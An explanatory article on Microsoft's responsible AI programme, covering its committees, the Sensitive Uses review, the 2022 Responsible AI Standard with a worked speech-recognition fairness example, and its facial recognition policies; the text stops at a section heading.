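# Microsoft's Responsible AI Governance: The Aether Committee, the Office of Responsible AI and the Responsible AI Standard

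## Principles, an advisory committee and a central office, 2016–2021

Microsoft's responsible AI programme is the set of principles, committees, rules and reviews through which the company decides which artificial intelligence (AI) products to build, sell or refuse. "Responsible AI" is the usual corporate term for making rules about how a company builds, sells and uses AI in order to limit harm to people. The programme began in 2016 with an advisory committee, Aether. Microsoft published six principles for AI in January 2018, set up a central Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and released a detailed internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in June 2022. It had rewritten the Standard by 2026. Most of the evidence about the programme comes from Microsoft or from the people who ran it.

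Companies set up such structures because good intentions alone do not stop a sale or delay a launch. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*, which summarises a case study of Microsoft written with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, calls this problem the "intention-action gap". The gap can arise because an engineer who worries about a product does not know whom to tell, or because a salesperson has little reason to ask awkward questions about what a customer will do with the software. Two teams may also answer the same request in opposite ways. A review body with a written procedure and records of past cases gives all of them a place to take such questions.

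### Tay and the call for a debate about values

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users found that they could get Tay to repeat inflammatory statements. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* recounts that the account was spreading hate within days. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. IT Pro judged that the company previously had little internal process to govern how it developed such technology.

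Three months later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, published an essay in Slate, "The Partnership of the Future". Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016) describes him as an optimist who thought self-learning machines could help conquer disease, ignorance and poverty, but he also wanted a debate about the values of the people and institutions building them. According to ASU News' *In the news* (2016), he proposed a more comprehensive set of rules for governing AI.

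IT Pro and the World Economic Forum both trace the later programme to Tay. The order of events supports this, but neither source quotes a decision-maker saying that Microsoft created the Aether Committee because of Tay.

### The founding of Aether

Aether originally stood for "AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research"; Microsoft later added "Effects". Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist and research director at Microsoft, founded the committee in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. The same page gives 2017 as the committee's first year.

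Other sources also disagree on the date. Microsoft's 2020 overview, *Our approach to responsible AI*, gives 2016, while IT Pro gives 2017. Fortune (2018) called the committee a "key new unit" in a reorganisation that Nadella announced in March 2018, and Microsoft's *AI is built on trust* (2018), published that April, referred to "forming an internal advisory committee". Probably Horvitz and Smith launched the idea in 2016, the committee began regular work in 2017, and the public heard of it in early 2018. This inference fits Horvitz's two dates and explains why journalists thought the committee was new.

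Accounts also differ on who founded the Aether Committee. In *Satya Nadella email to employees*, Nadella (2018) credited Smith and Harry Shum, then head of the AI and research division, but not Horvitz. Microsoft's biography of Horvitz says he founded and chairs the committee. Nadella may have named only the executives in charge.

Aether drew its members from engineering, research, consulting and the legal department, and later from sales and the office of the chief economist too. Much of its detailed work took place in working groups under expert co-chairs. Microsoft listed six in 2020:

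- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility, meaning whether people can follow why a system recommends something
- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

The groups produced software as well as advice. Fairlearn helps developers assess and improve the fairness of a model, and InterpretML helps them explain its behaviour. A separate Aether project in 2019 explored technical ways to certify the source of pictures and recordings. It led to a collaboration with the BBC, CBC and the New York Times, and eventually to the Content Credentials standard. Aether has also studied technology before its release, including GPT-4.

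The sensitive uses group discussed cases and referred the challenging or novel ones to the full committee. According to Horvitz's website, the committee took questions that remained open to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, who made the decisions. It gave them summaries that often set out several options and the trade-offs of each.

In a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, Horvitz said that the committee "has teeth", GeekWire reported. He said Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" and had written limits into others, including bans on certain uses for face recognition. A clarified report in CIO Dive describes the buyers as potential customers, which suggests that Microsoft turned down new business rather than cancelling existing contracts. Horvitz did not identify the customers or applications, and Microsoft gave no further details when GeekWire asked.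 If his account is right, executives sometimes took the committee's advice even when it lost the company revenue, but it is not known how often they overruled it.

### The six principles

Aether needed principles to judge cases against, and Microsoft published six in a book, *The Future Computed* (2018). Axios' *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI* (2018) dates the book's online release to 17 January 2018. Smith and Shum wrote the foreword. According to Microsoft, the six principles grew out of an earlier set from 2016. The six are broad, but the book's discussion of each leads to questions that a product team could try to answer.

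| Principle | Wording in *The Future Computed*, abridged | A practical question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI systems should treat all people fairly | Do the training data include the kinds of people on whom the customer will use the system? |
| Reliability and safety | AI systems should perform reliably and safely | Does a system that spots misplaced objects still work in a badly lit room? |
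| Privacy and security | AI systems should be secure and respect privacy | Can the team say when it collected a person's data, on what terms, and who has used them since? |
| Inclusiveness | AI systems should empower everyone and engage people | Does the design shut out people who cannot see or hear well? |
| Transparency | AI systems should be understandable | Could a simpler model, one that people can follow, do the same job? |
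| Accountability | The people who design and deploy AI systems must be accountable for how they operate | Who answers for a wrong decision, and who checks that the safeguards still work? |

One of the book's examples shows why a team cannot settle such questions by measuring accuracy alone. Researchers built a system to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned that people with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. The correlation was real, but it existed because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and gave these patients faster and fuller care. If nobody had noticed, the system might have recommended against admitting them.

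The other example concerns a loan score. Suppose a bank's software accurately gives an applicant a 70 per cent likelihood of default. Of every 100 applicants with that score, 70 would default and 30 would repay. A loan officer who reads the score as "bad credit risk" and rejects all 100 treats those 30 unfairly, even though the score is accurate. The harm comes from how the bank uses the score, which is a good argument for reviewing how a customer means to use a system as well as how Microsoft built it.

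The book treats transparency and accountability as foundations for the other four principles, and Microsoft still presented the same six principles in that arrangement in 2026. They have probably lasted partly because they are so general. For example, "Treat all people fairly" sets no limit on how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another, and does not specify who should measure the difference or hold back a product that fails.

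### Why the committee was not enough

In January 2021, Microsoft wrote in a blog post about its responsible AI programme that principles are necessary but "having them alone is not enough". According to IT Pro, Aether was a non-binding advisory body that could not create or enforce policy, and its limits soon became clear. Horvitz's website gives a gentler but compatible account, in which the committee "helped to spawn" the Office of Responsible AI, which took over several of its functions and made them more formal. A committee of senior people can think well about hard cases, but getting a workforce of more than 145,000 to report those cases, and deciding similar cases consistently, requires permanent staff with a mandate to write company rules.

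Horvitz's date of 2019 for the founding of the Office of Responsible AI is better supported than IT Pro's date of 2018. Natasha Crampton began leading the Office in July 2019, and Microsoft counts the Office's case reviews from that month.

The Office took over the review of Sensitive Uses, which Aether had started. The Office also wrote the company's internal AI rules, with help from Aether's experts, and worked with outsiders on policy. Aether kept its advisory role and shifted its focus to new technology and emerging problems.

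Microsoft's training material for other organisations divides the Office's work into four functions:

- **Internal policy** means setting company-wide rules and defining which team is responsible for what. The first version of the Responsible AI Standard, which went to staff in autumn 2019, belongs here.
- **Enablement** means preparing employees, customers and partners to follow responsible AI practices. In 2020 a compulsory introductory course reached more than 145,000 employees.
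- **Case management** is the review of Sensitive Uses.
- **Public policy** means helping to shape new laws, norms and standards.

The Office judges Microsoft's own projects and also speaks for Microsoft in debates about how governments should regulate such projects, which is a little awkward. The arrangement helps reviewers learn early what the law does not cover, but it leaves the Office some way short of being an independent watchdog.

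### Champions and executives

Microsoft calls its arrangement a hub-and-spoke model, which it had already used for privacy, security and accessibility. The hub consisted of the Office, Aether and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), an engineering group that built tools to help product teams follow the rules. The spokes are the Responsible AI Champions ("Champs"), employees in engineering and sales groups who help colleagues apply the rules and pass on difficult cases.

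Leaders of those groups nominate the Champions, who do this work on top of a full-time job. Champions explain the principles to colleagues, help teams carry out the required practices, advise managers on possible harms, identify and escalate Sensitive Uses, and recruit others to help. Microsoft describes their task as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". A Champion knows the product and the people, which a central reviewer usually does not. But a Champion has no stated power to stop anything, and the leaders who nominated the Champion may be the ones whose deal is in question.

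Tying such advice to employees' careers can give it more weight. The World Economic Forum found that the Cognition team, whose work included computer vision and augmented reality, had added responsible AI goals to its employees' regular performance evaluations, and that other teams were adopting the practice.

Smith was the programme's executive sponsor and its public advocate. In the foreword to *The Future Computed*, he and Shum called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that ethical principles and best practices would suffice without law. He later spoke publicly about a police contract that Microsoft had refused. He and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, came to oversee the Responsible AI Council, an executive forum. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) describes the council as organising the leadership of the whole effort.

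Horvitz chaired Aether. Crampton moved from being Aether's chief counsel to running the Office. She signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* as Chief Responsible AI Officer.

### What counts as a Sensitive Use

The review of Sensitive Uses is the part of the programme that bears most directly on what Microsoft sells. Aether's working group proposed the criteria in 2017. In the full wording on Horvitz's website, a proposed product or service qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any one of three things:

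1. causing significant physical or psychological injury to an individual;
2. having a consequential negative impact on someone's legal position or life opportunities, which includes immigration or marital status, rights in a criminal case, and access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare;
3. restricting or undermining human rights, such as privacy, free expression, freedom of movement, peaceful assembly and freedom from discrimination.

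Horvitz's website calls the definition "remarkably stable", and its three-part core has lasted, though the wording has changed. GeekWire reported that in his 2018 talk Horvitz spoke of denying people resources and services, raising the risk of death or serious injury, and facilitating human rights violations, and that he listed voter manipulation alongside them. IT Pro's 2020 list includes anything involving the public sector, a category missing from the other versions. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* lists "denial of consequential services", "risk of harm" and "infringement on human rights". Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) shortens the three parts to life opportunities, physical safety and human rights.

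The shift from "denial of services" to "life opportunities" extends the test to the terms on which people receive credit, as well as whether they receive it. The fuller wording therefore covers software that never rejects mortgage applicants but quotes some of them a worse interest rate, which a test about denial, read strictly, would miss. It also names misuse, so a team cannot escape review by pointing to a harmless intended purpose. However, its threshold looks somewhat higher, because it requires a significant probability, whereas the training page covers uses that "might" lead directly to a denial.

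### How a review works

According to Microsoft's training page, the procedure starts when an employee, such as a seller talking to a customer or an engineer on an internal project, notices that a proposal meets one of the criteria and reports it through a central submission tool. The tool routes the report to the local Champion. The reliance on employees to report is the weakest part of the process, since a proposal that nobody flags gets no review. The 2022 Standard tightened the process by requiring every team to answer screening questions in an Impact Assessment, which records a system's purpose and possible harms, and to report any Sensitive Use to the Office.

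The Champion then establishes the facts with the Office and the team that wants to go ahead, using a guided assessment of how the system would affect individuals and society. Microsoft wrote in 2021 that experience had taught reviewers to look especially closely at how failure or misuse would affect the people concerned and whether the technology was ready for the particular use. Whether a product passes can depend on the setting.

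Reviewers then search for precedent. If they have already dealt with a similar scenario, the earlier guidance can settle the new case, which saves time and keeps decisions consistent. Microsoft has described only selected cases in public, so a refused customer cannot easily find out whether a competitor got a different answer.

If a case had no precedent or needed more expertise, the Champion presented it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, whose members came from several fields. The group examined the details, compared earlier decisions and drew up recommendations for the team and sometimes for the whole company. Cases it could not settle went to the full Aether Committee, and from there to the Senior Leadership Team, which decided on novel, high-impact matters.

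Reviewers can make a project conditional on technical safeguards, training for the system's operators, a human check on its output or a narrower scope. They can also advise a team to drop the project. Sometimes they may approve only part of a request. When a law enforcement agency asked for face recognition, the panel rejected its use at traffic stops but allowed a limited trial inside prisons. Some refusals become general prohibitions. Microsoft reported more than two hundred reviews between July 2019 and January 2021 but did not say how many ended in refusal.

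The sources don't make clear who could block a product. Horvitz's website mentions "potential gating" by the review committee, which implies that the committee could hold a product back. Microsoft's training page describes the committee as giving recommendations and advice, and says the Senior Leadership Team, whose members are also responsible for the company's sales, decides the most serious cases. On either reading, a project team that disagreed with the committee could hope for a different decision from more senior people. Permanent staff later replaced the committee, and by the time of Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team handled the reviews and advised product teams.

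## The Responsible AI Standard of June 2022

The review of Sensitive Uses dealt with difficult cases one at a time, but most product teams needed written rules that they could follow during ordinary development. Microsoft tried out its first attempt, the Standard of autumn 2019, in ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The groups and teams valued its examples of how problems arise, but Microsoft wrote in 2021 that they sometimes struggled with its "open-endedness". They wanted concrete requirements, templates and a better fit with the way they already built software.

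Microsoft previewed version 2 to employees in early 2021 and published the finished text in June 2022. Microsoft's reference guide to the Standard credits a core working group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers. The group followed the EU's proposed AI Act as it worked. Microsoft said it published the text to share what it had learned, invite feedback and contribute to the debate about norms while the law was still catching up. Publication also showed legislators the company's own model while the EU was still working on its law, though Microsoft did not list this among its reasons.

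### From principle to tool

The Standard has four levels, a design that Microsoft partly took from a German framework of 2020, *From Principles to Practice*. A principle such as fairness breaks down into goals, which are outcomes that a team must work towards. Each goal has requirements, the steps that the team must take, and some requirements come with recommended tools. For example, goal F1 under fairness is a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. Under requirement F1.4, the team must write down the largest difference in performance that it will accept between groups. The team can use Fairlearn to measure the difference, but it does not have to.

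The text Microsoft released contains 17 goals and 87 numbered requirements. Nine of the goals apply to every AI system, and the other eight apply only to some.

| Principle | Goals for every AI system | Goals for some systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fitness for purpose; A4 data governance and management; A5 human oversight and control | None |
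| Transparency | T2 communication to stakeholders | T1 intelligibility, if the output informs decisions by or about people; T3 disclosure, if the system imitates a person or produces realistic images, audio or video |
| Fairness | None | F1 quality of service, if groups might receive worse service and Microsoft could remedy this by building the system differently; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities, in essential areas such as housing; F3 stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, if the system describes or depicts people, cultures or society |
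| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation | None |
| Privacy and security | None | PS1 and PS2, if Microsoft's Privacy Standard or Security Policy applies |
| Inclusiveness | None | I1, if Microsoft's Accessibility Standards apply |

The privacy, security and inclusiveness goals have no requirements of their own. Each is a single sentence that refers teams to an existing company policy. The only inclusiveness goal concerns accessibility, which is rather narrow for a principle meant to empower everyone.

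### Requirements for every system

A team must complete an Impact Assessment early, usually while defining the product, and get its reviewers' approval before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. The team also uses the assessment to check for Sensitive Uses, which it must report to the Office of Responsible AI, and for Restricted Uses, on which the Office has placed specific limits.

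Fitness for purpose (A3) concerns whether the system solves the problem. For every model in the system, the team must document how well the inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for. The Impact Assessment Guide, released alongside the Standard (Microsoft, 2022), gives the example of pictures of people smiling: "Emotion is an internal state, while smiling is not". Software that detects smiles perfectly therefore still does not measure emotion. Microsoft applied similar reasoning when it withdrew the Azure Face feature that tried to infer people's emotions from their faces.

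The team then chooses performance measures, tests the system and gives customers the evidence. The Guide's generous list of acceptable evidence includes experiments and user studies, but also marketing reports, which can show that customers want a product without showing that it works.

Human oversight (A5) requires the team to name the people who will run, supervise and troubleshoot the system. The team must design the system so that these people know how to interpret its behaviour, when to override it and how to resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It must then test whether they can do this with a near-final version in realistic conditions.

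Goal T1 adds a similar test for systems that inform decisions by or about people. Both the person who decides and the person affected must be able to interpret the output reasonably well. Microsoft says the Standard requires such tests because research had shown that intuitions about what people find intelligible can be wrong, even when those people are data scientists.

A4 requires the team to work out what data the system needs, given its uses, the people it affects and the places where it will operate, and to check every data set against those needs. T2 requires the team to publish a document describing the system's capabilities, limits and test results. For platform services, which other companies build into their own products, this document is a Transparency Note.

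The reliability goals extend these duties past launch. Under RS1 the team records the conditions in which the system works, such as the range of lighting for a camera, and an acceptable error rate under those conditions. Under RS2 it plans for predictable failures and records how long it would need to turn off a feature or return the whole system to an earlier version. Under RS3 it must monitor the system, give customers and the public ways to report problems, and keep repeating many of its pre-release tests.

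One of the Microsoft Guide's examples shows why a single round of testing is not enough. An infrared camera that verifies people logging in to a device fails five times more often at weekends, because people then log in from places with more infrared light. A laboratory test would probably have missed this problem.

### Fairness goals and the speech recognition study

The fairness goals address three different harms. F1 covers software that works worse for some groups, F2 covers software that gives some groups fewer resources or opportunities, and F3 covers software that portrays some groups badly.

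F2 applies to systems that directly affect access to finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The team must set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. F3 would cover, for instance, a captioning system that writes "CEO" only under pictures of white men. Teams must test for such output and try to reduce it, but they do not have to set a threshold. The Standard acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced.

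Microsoft had learned about the harm behind F1 from outsiders. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and by length, for a total of 19.8 hours. They then compared each machine transcript with a human one by calculating the word error rate:

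WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. Averaged over the five systems, the error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system performed best overall, but its rates were still 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers.

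To find the cause, the researchers also compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words. Microsoft's error rates were lower on these phrases, but the disparity remained, at 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers. Differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain this, so the cause was probably the acoustic model, the part of the system that handles sound. It had probably been trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

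The study's Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and its white speakers in California, so regional accents may account for some of the gap. However, error rates were higher for people whose speech had more features of African American Vernacular English, and two very different Californian communities had similar rates. Both findings suggest that region was not the main cause.

F1 would require a team with such results to identify the groups at risk, including groups defined by a combination of factors. Koenecke and colleagues showed why combinations matter when they found an average error rate of 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women. The team would then have to document any minimum level of performance for all groups and the maximum difference between them.

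If a team had decided that no group's error rate should exceed 0.20 and that the gap between groups should not exceed 0.05, Microsoft's system of 2020 would have failed on both counts, with a rate of 0.27 for Black speakers and a gap of 0.12. The team would have had to reconsider its training data and design, try to narrow the gap, document any factors, such as background noise, that justified the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. But the Standard would also have allowed the team to choose limits of 0.30 and 0.15, and the same system would have passed.

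It also lets the team decide whether to measure the difference in absolute or relative terms, which can change the result. On the full clips, the absolute gap was 0.12, and Black speakers' error rate was 1.8 times that of white speakers. On the identical phrases, the absolute gap halved to 0.06, but the ratio rose slightly to about 1.9. The system's results on the phrases would therefore have met an absolute limit of 0.10 but exceeded a relative limit of 1.5.

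Microsoft acknowledged in 2022 that its pre-release testing "had not accounted satisfactorily" for the diversity of speech. It had brought in a sociolinguist and tried to collect more varied recordings, but found it difficult to collect data from communities respectfully. The company said the Standard records the approach it took, but it did not publish new error rates for Black and white speakers with the announcement.

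Microsoft's later documents did not settle the matter either. The Transparency Note *Use cases for Speech to text* said in October 2024 that the company tested each version to make sure it performed "without a large gap" between groups of speakers. The note gave no error rates by group and promised more granular results "soon". A new model had to cut the error rate by at least 5 per cent, for example from 0.20 to 0.19, in every kind of use, such as dictation and call centres. A model could meet this condition without narrowing the gap between groups.

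In November 2025, Microsoft's *Speech-to-text fairness information* described an assessment by age and gender, done with advice from outside sociolinguists. The assessment did not cover race, the subject of the 2020 study. F1 requires disclosure only where performance may miss a team's targets, so the omission could mean that the system met a target for race or that the team never set one.

The problem has persisted elsewhere in the industry. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a May 2026 review, cites a study of home healthcare in which an Amazon system had a median error rate of 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients.

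### An Impact Assessment for a hospital

The Microsoft Guide describes a fictional team's assessment of HEROS, a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. HEROS is trained on data from a single hospital.

The team begins by listing every use it can think of, however outlandish. It designs and tests for two intended uses, in which staff allocate beds to surgery patients and administrators schedule nurses' shifts. Two others are foreseeable but unsupported. Staff might refuse treatment because HEROS predicts a full hospital, and an insurer might refuse to pay for a stay longer than HEROS predicted. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts counts as misuse. The team concludes that all five are Sensitive Uses and reports HEROS to the Office of Responsible AI.

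Next the team identifies stakeholders, the people each intended use could affect. For bed allocation, nurses and administrative staff are the users. The team lists scheduled and emergency surgery patients separately, because the model may predict emergencies less accurately and staff who handle them may be under more stress. It leaves out past patients, whose anonymised records trained the model, on the grounds that HEROS can no longer affect them.

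It then records benefits and harms for each group. A patient with a scheduled operation could plan childcare around the predicted stay. But if HEROS allocated beds without human approval, a wrong prediction could cut short the patient's recovery. The same could happen if staff did not know how to interpret a prediction.

The most instructive harm is to poorer patients, who may have left hospital early in the past because they could not afford to stay. The model could therefore predict short stays for them even when they are seriously ill. The team considers F1, quality of service, but chooses F2, allocation, because HEROS distributes healthcare. F2 is also the better choice because a model that correctly predicts when poorer patients will leave could pass an accuracy test while still giving them too little time in a bed.

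The team plans to compare predictions and bed allocation for poorer patients with those for other groups, and to redesign the system if it finds disparities. It must devise its own remedies for harms that none of the 17 goals addresses. It also needs guidance from the Office on the harms that make HEROS a Sensitive Use.

The last step is sign-off. Microsoft's (2022) template requires, at minimum, that the PM (the product or program manager) verify that the assessment is complete. The team must also get any other approvals its organisation requires. Each reviewer confirms that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise", but the form has no line in which a reviewer declares that the remaining risk is acceptable.

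### How binding the text is

An auditor with access to Microsoft's files could fairly easily check many of the requirements, such as whether a team obtained approval before development, made a yearly update, recorded a rollback time or published a Transparency Note.

It is much harder to check whether a system is good enough to release, because teams write their own "Responsible Release Criteria" for fitness for purpose, human oversight, intelligibility, disclosure and the first two fairness goals. They also set their own acceptable error rates. The Standard reasonably sets no numerical limits on errors or disparities, since no one error rate would suit both a spelling checker and a medical device. But the check then depends heavily on reviewers who are willing to reject a lenient target, and the team finds those reviewers through its own organisation's compliance process.

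The consequences of missing the criteria also vary from goal to goal.

| Situation | What the team must do | Whom it must involve |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence does not support an intended use (A3) | Stop promoting the use and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system; then correct the documentation | Nobody specified |
| Human oversight or intelligibility falls short (A5, T1) | Write a plan for managing the gap until it can close it | Named reviewers, plus the Office for Sensitive Uses |
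| Performance or allocation differs too much between groups (F1, F2) | Reconsider the design, document justifiable factors and publish remaining differences | A company attorney, on trade-offs |
| Reliability falls short (RS1) | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation | Nobody specified |
| A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements falls short (RS3) | Submit the results for a decision | The Office, which decides how to proceed |
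| A system stops meeting its targets after release (RS3) | Make and carry out a plan to close the gap | Named reviewers, plus the Office for Sensitive Uses |

The text clearly gives the decision to the Office only for the Sensitive Use with extra requirements. For most of the others, a team can apparently release a system that misses its own criteria if it has a plan or an explanation. The reviewers could still object, because the team must update the Impact Assessment and go through another review before each new release stage. But the published text has no general clause on exceptions, so it is unclear who may excuse a team from a requirement altogether.

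Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the public edition of the standard, which also lacks the list of Restricted Uses. The company released a blank template and an invented case with it, but no completed assessments from real products. Customers and researchers can read the Transparency Notes but cannot compare them with the targets the teams originally set.

### How practitioners use such assessments

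Microsoft said in 2022 that Impact Assessments "have proven valuable" in getting teams to explore harms at the earliest design stages. It did not say how many products changed as a result.

Microsoft cites research on its own staff, but this mostly concerns how the Standard was developed. A large 2019 study of the company's machine-learning practitioners informed the goals, and internal studies examined how product teams understood proposed requirements. Many elements of a fairness checklist that Michael Madaio and colleagues had designed with practitioners became requirements. This research was a sensible way to draft rules that people could follow, but it does not show whether the finished rules prevent harm.

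The broadest recent evidence covers the industry as a whole. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but the review does not evaluate Microsoft. It found that awareness had grown, the work had become more professional and companies were adopting more toolkits, guidelines and documentation. Practitioners still lacked training and organisational support, and the tools often did not fit their product or industry.

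Microsoft has tried to meet the need for training with Envision AI, a workshop where employees practise completing an impact assessment using real scenarios. Using one template for every kind of system is harder to reconcile with the finding about fit, although the conditional goals help a little.

Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The literature therefore offers much better evidence about what practitioners find difficult than about whether an assessment makes a product safer.

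Favourable tests of these tools may overstate how well they work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), which names Microsoft's template as an example, points out that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for evaluations, and that earlier studies did not control for this. The attitude in its title is a particular risk for the Standard, because the team itself states whether each conditional goal applies. A sceptical team must give a reason for ruling out a fairness or transparency goal, but a reviewer must catch a poor one.

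Teamwork is another weak point. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) observes that most methods support individuals or let colleagues fill in a form together, and that their designers neither built nor tested them for group deliberation. Microsoft's Guide is better on paper, since it tells teams to hold at least one session for each activity and to invite colleagues with different expertise. But one member of a busy team could still write most of the document alone, with only a brief meeting at the end.

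People outside the company have a smaller role in the process. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with practitioners across roles and industries, reports a disconnect between guidance on involving stakeholders and what commercial developers do. The same problem could arise at Microsoft, because the Standard requires teams to identify the people a system may harm but only recommends working with members of the affected groups. In the Guide's case study, the team works out what could go wrong for patients by following prompts and talking among themselves, without consulting any patients.

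## Facial recognition and the end of emotion inference in Azure Face

Microsoft sells face analysis mainly through Azure Face, a cloud service that other organisations build into their own software. Its detection feature finds a face in a picture. Its recognition features match a face to a person by comparing two pictures (verification) or searching a set of enrolled faces (identification). Other features estimate attributes such as age, gender and, until Microsoft withdrew it, emotion. The company has restricted recognition and attribute estimation for different reasons.

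### The Gender Shades study

The best-known early evidence against the service concerned its guesses about gender. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 per cent of one existing set of test photographs and about 86 per cent of another, so they built a more balanced set.

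It contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017 and counted the mistakes.

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
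|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product had the best average accuracy, but it still misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have caused this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and high-resolution. There the product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, so picture quality cannot fully explain the gap.

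The study did not test whether the software could recognise individuals, and the researchers called for separate work on that. The results bear directly on the gender feature and only indirectly on police use of face recognition. Microsoft's initial response was to repair the feature. Its May 2018 release notes list a "significantly" improved gender attribute but give no error rates.

### From a call for regulation to a halt on police sales

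In June 2018, during the controversy over separating immigrant families at the US border, Twitter users noticed an old Microsoft blog post about a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The post said the agency might use facial recognition. Smith replied in July, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), that the contract covered email, calendars and documents, not facial recognition. He also asked Congress for a bipartisan expert commission and, eventually, a law.

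He argued, partly on democratic grounds, that elected governments should regulate companies and that unelected companies should not have to regulate governments. He also made a commercial argument that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor makes the sale. In the meantime, Microsoft had turned down some customers, partly on Aether's advice.

By December, in Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, Smith was asking for laws that would make vendors explain their products' limits and open them to independent testing. Organisations using the technology would have to put up clear notices and have a qualified person review results before making consequential decisions. Police could track a specified person in public only with a court order or in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury. The proposal on consent was much weaker, since shoppers would consent just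 by entering a shop with a notice outside. Smith acknowledged that European law already went further.

He also announced six principles for Microsoft's facial recognition work: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Microsoft promised to prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service and to refuse deployments that it believed would endanger democratic freedoms, but on human control and consent it promised only to "encourage" customers. The ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018) welcomed Smith's recognition of the dangers.

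On 11 June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Smith said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition technology to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". IBM had left the facial recognition market that Monday, and Amazon had paused police sales for a year on the Wednesday. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), Smith also said that no US police department was then a customer, so the promise affected only future sales.

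It also left out federal agencies. A week later the American Civil Liberties Union released emails from September 2017 to December 2018 about Microsoft's dealings with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* reports that Microsoft repeatedly urged the DEA to buy its facial recognition system, gave demonstrations and a training session at its office in Reston, Virginia, and that the agency ran a pilot. The DEA apparently declined in November 2018, partly because of public concern about the FBI's use of face data, according to Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly tried to sell facial recognition tech to the DEA*. Much of this sales effort took place in the year Smith was calling for regulation.

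Microsoft did not immediately comment to BuzzFeed News on whether it supplied federal law enforcement. In June 2026, the Microsoft Transparency Note for Azure Face prohibited use by or for "state or local police in the U.S." but still did not mention federal agencies.

Outside the United States, Microsoft allows some police uses. Public bodies may apply to use identification to find missing people, to help prosecute or defend an adult suspect already in custody, or to respond to an emergency, which Microsoft defines almost exactly as Smith did in 2018. But Microsoft bars police everywhere from running live recognition on body-worn, dashboard or other mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. In May 2024 it extended this ban to its Azure OpenAI Service and also banned emotion recognition there, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial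 recognition* reported.

### Three requests from a law enforcement agency

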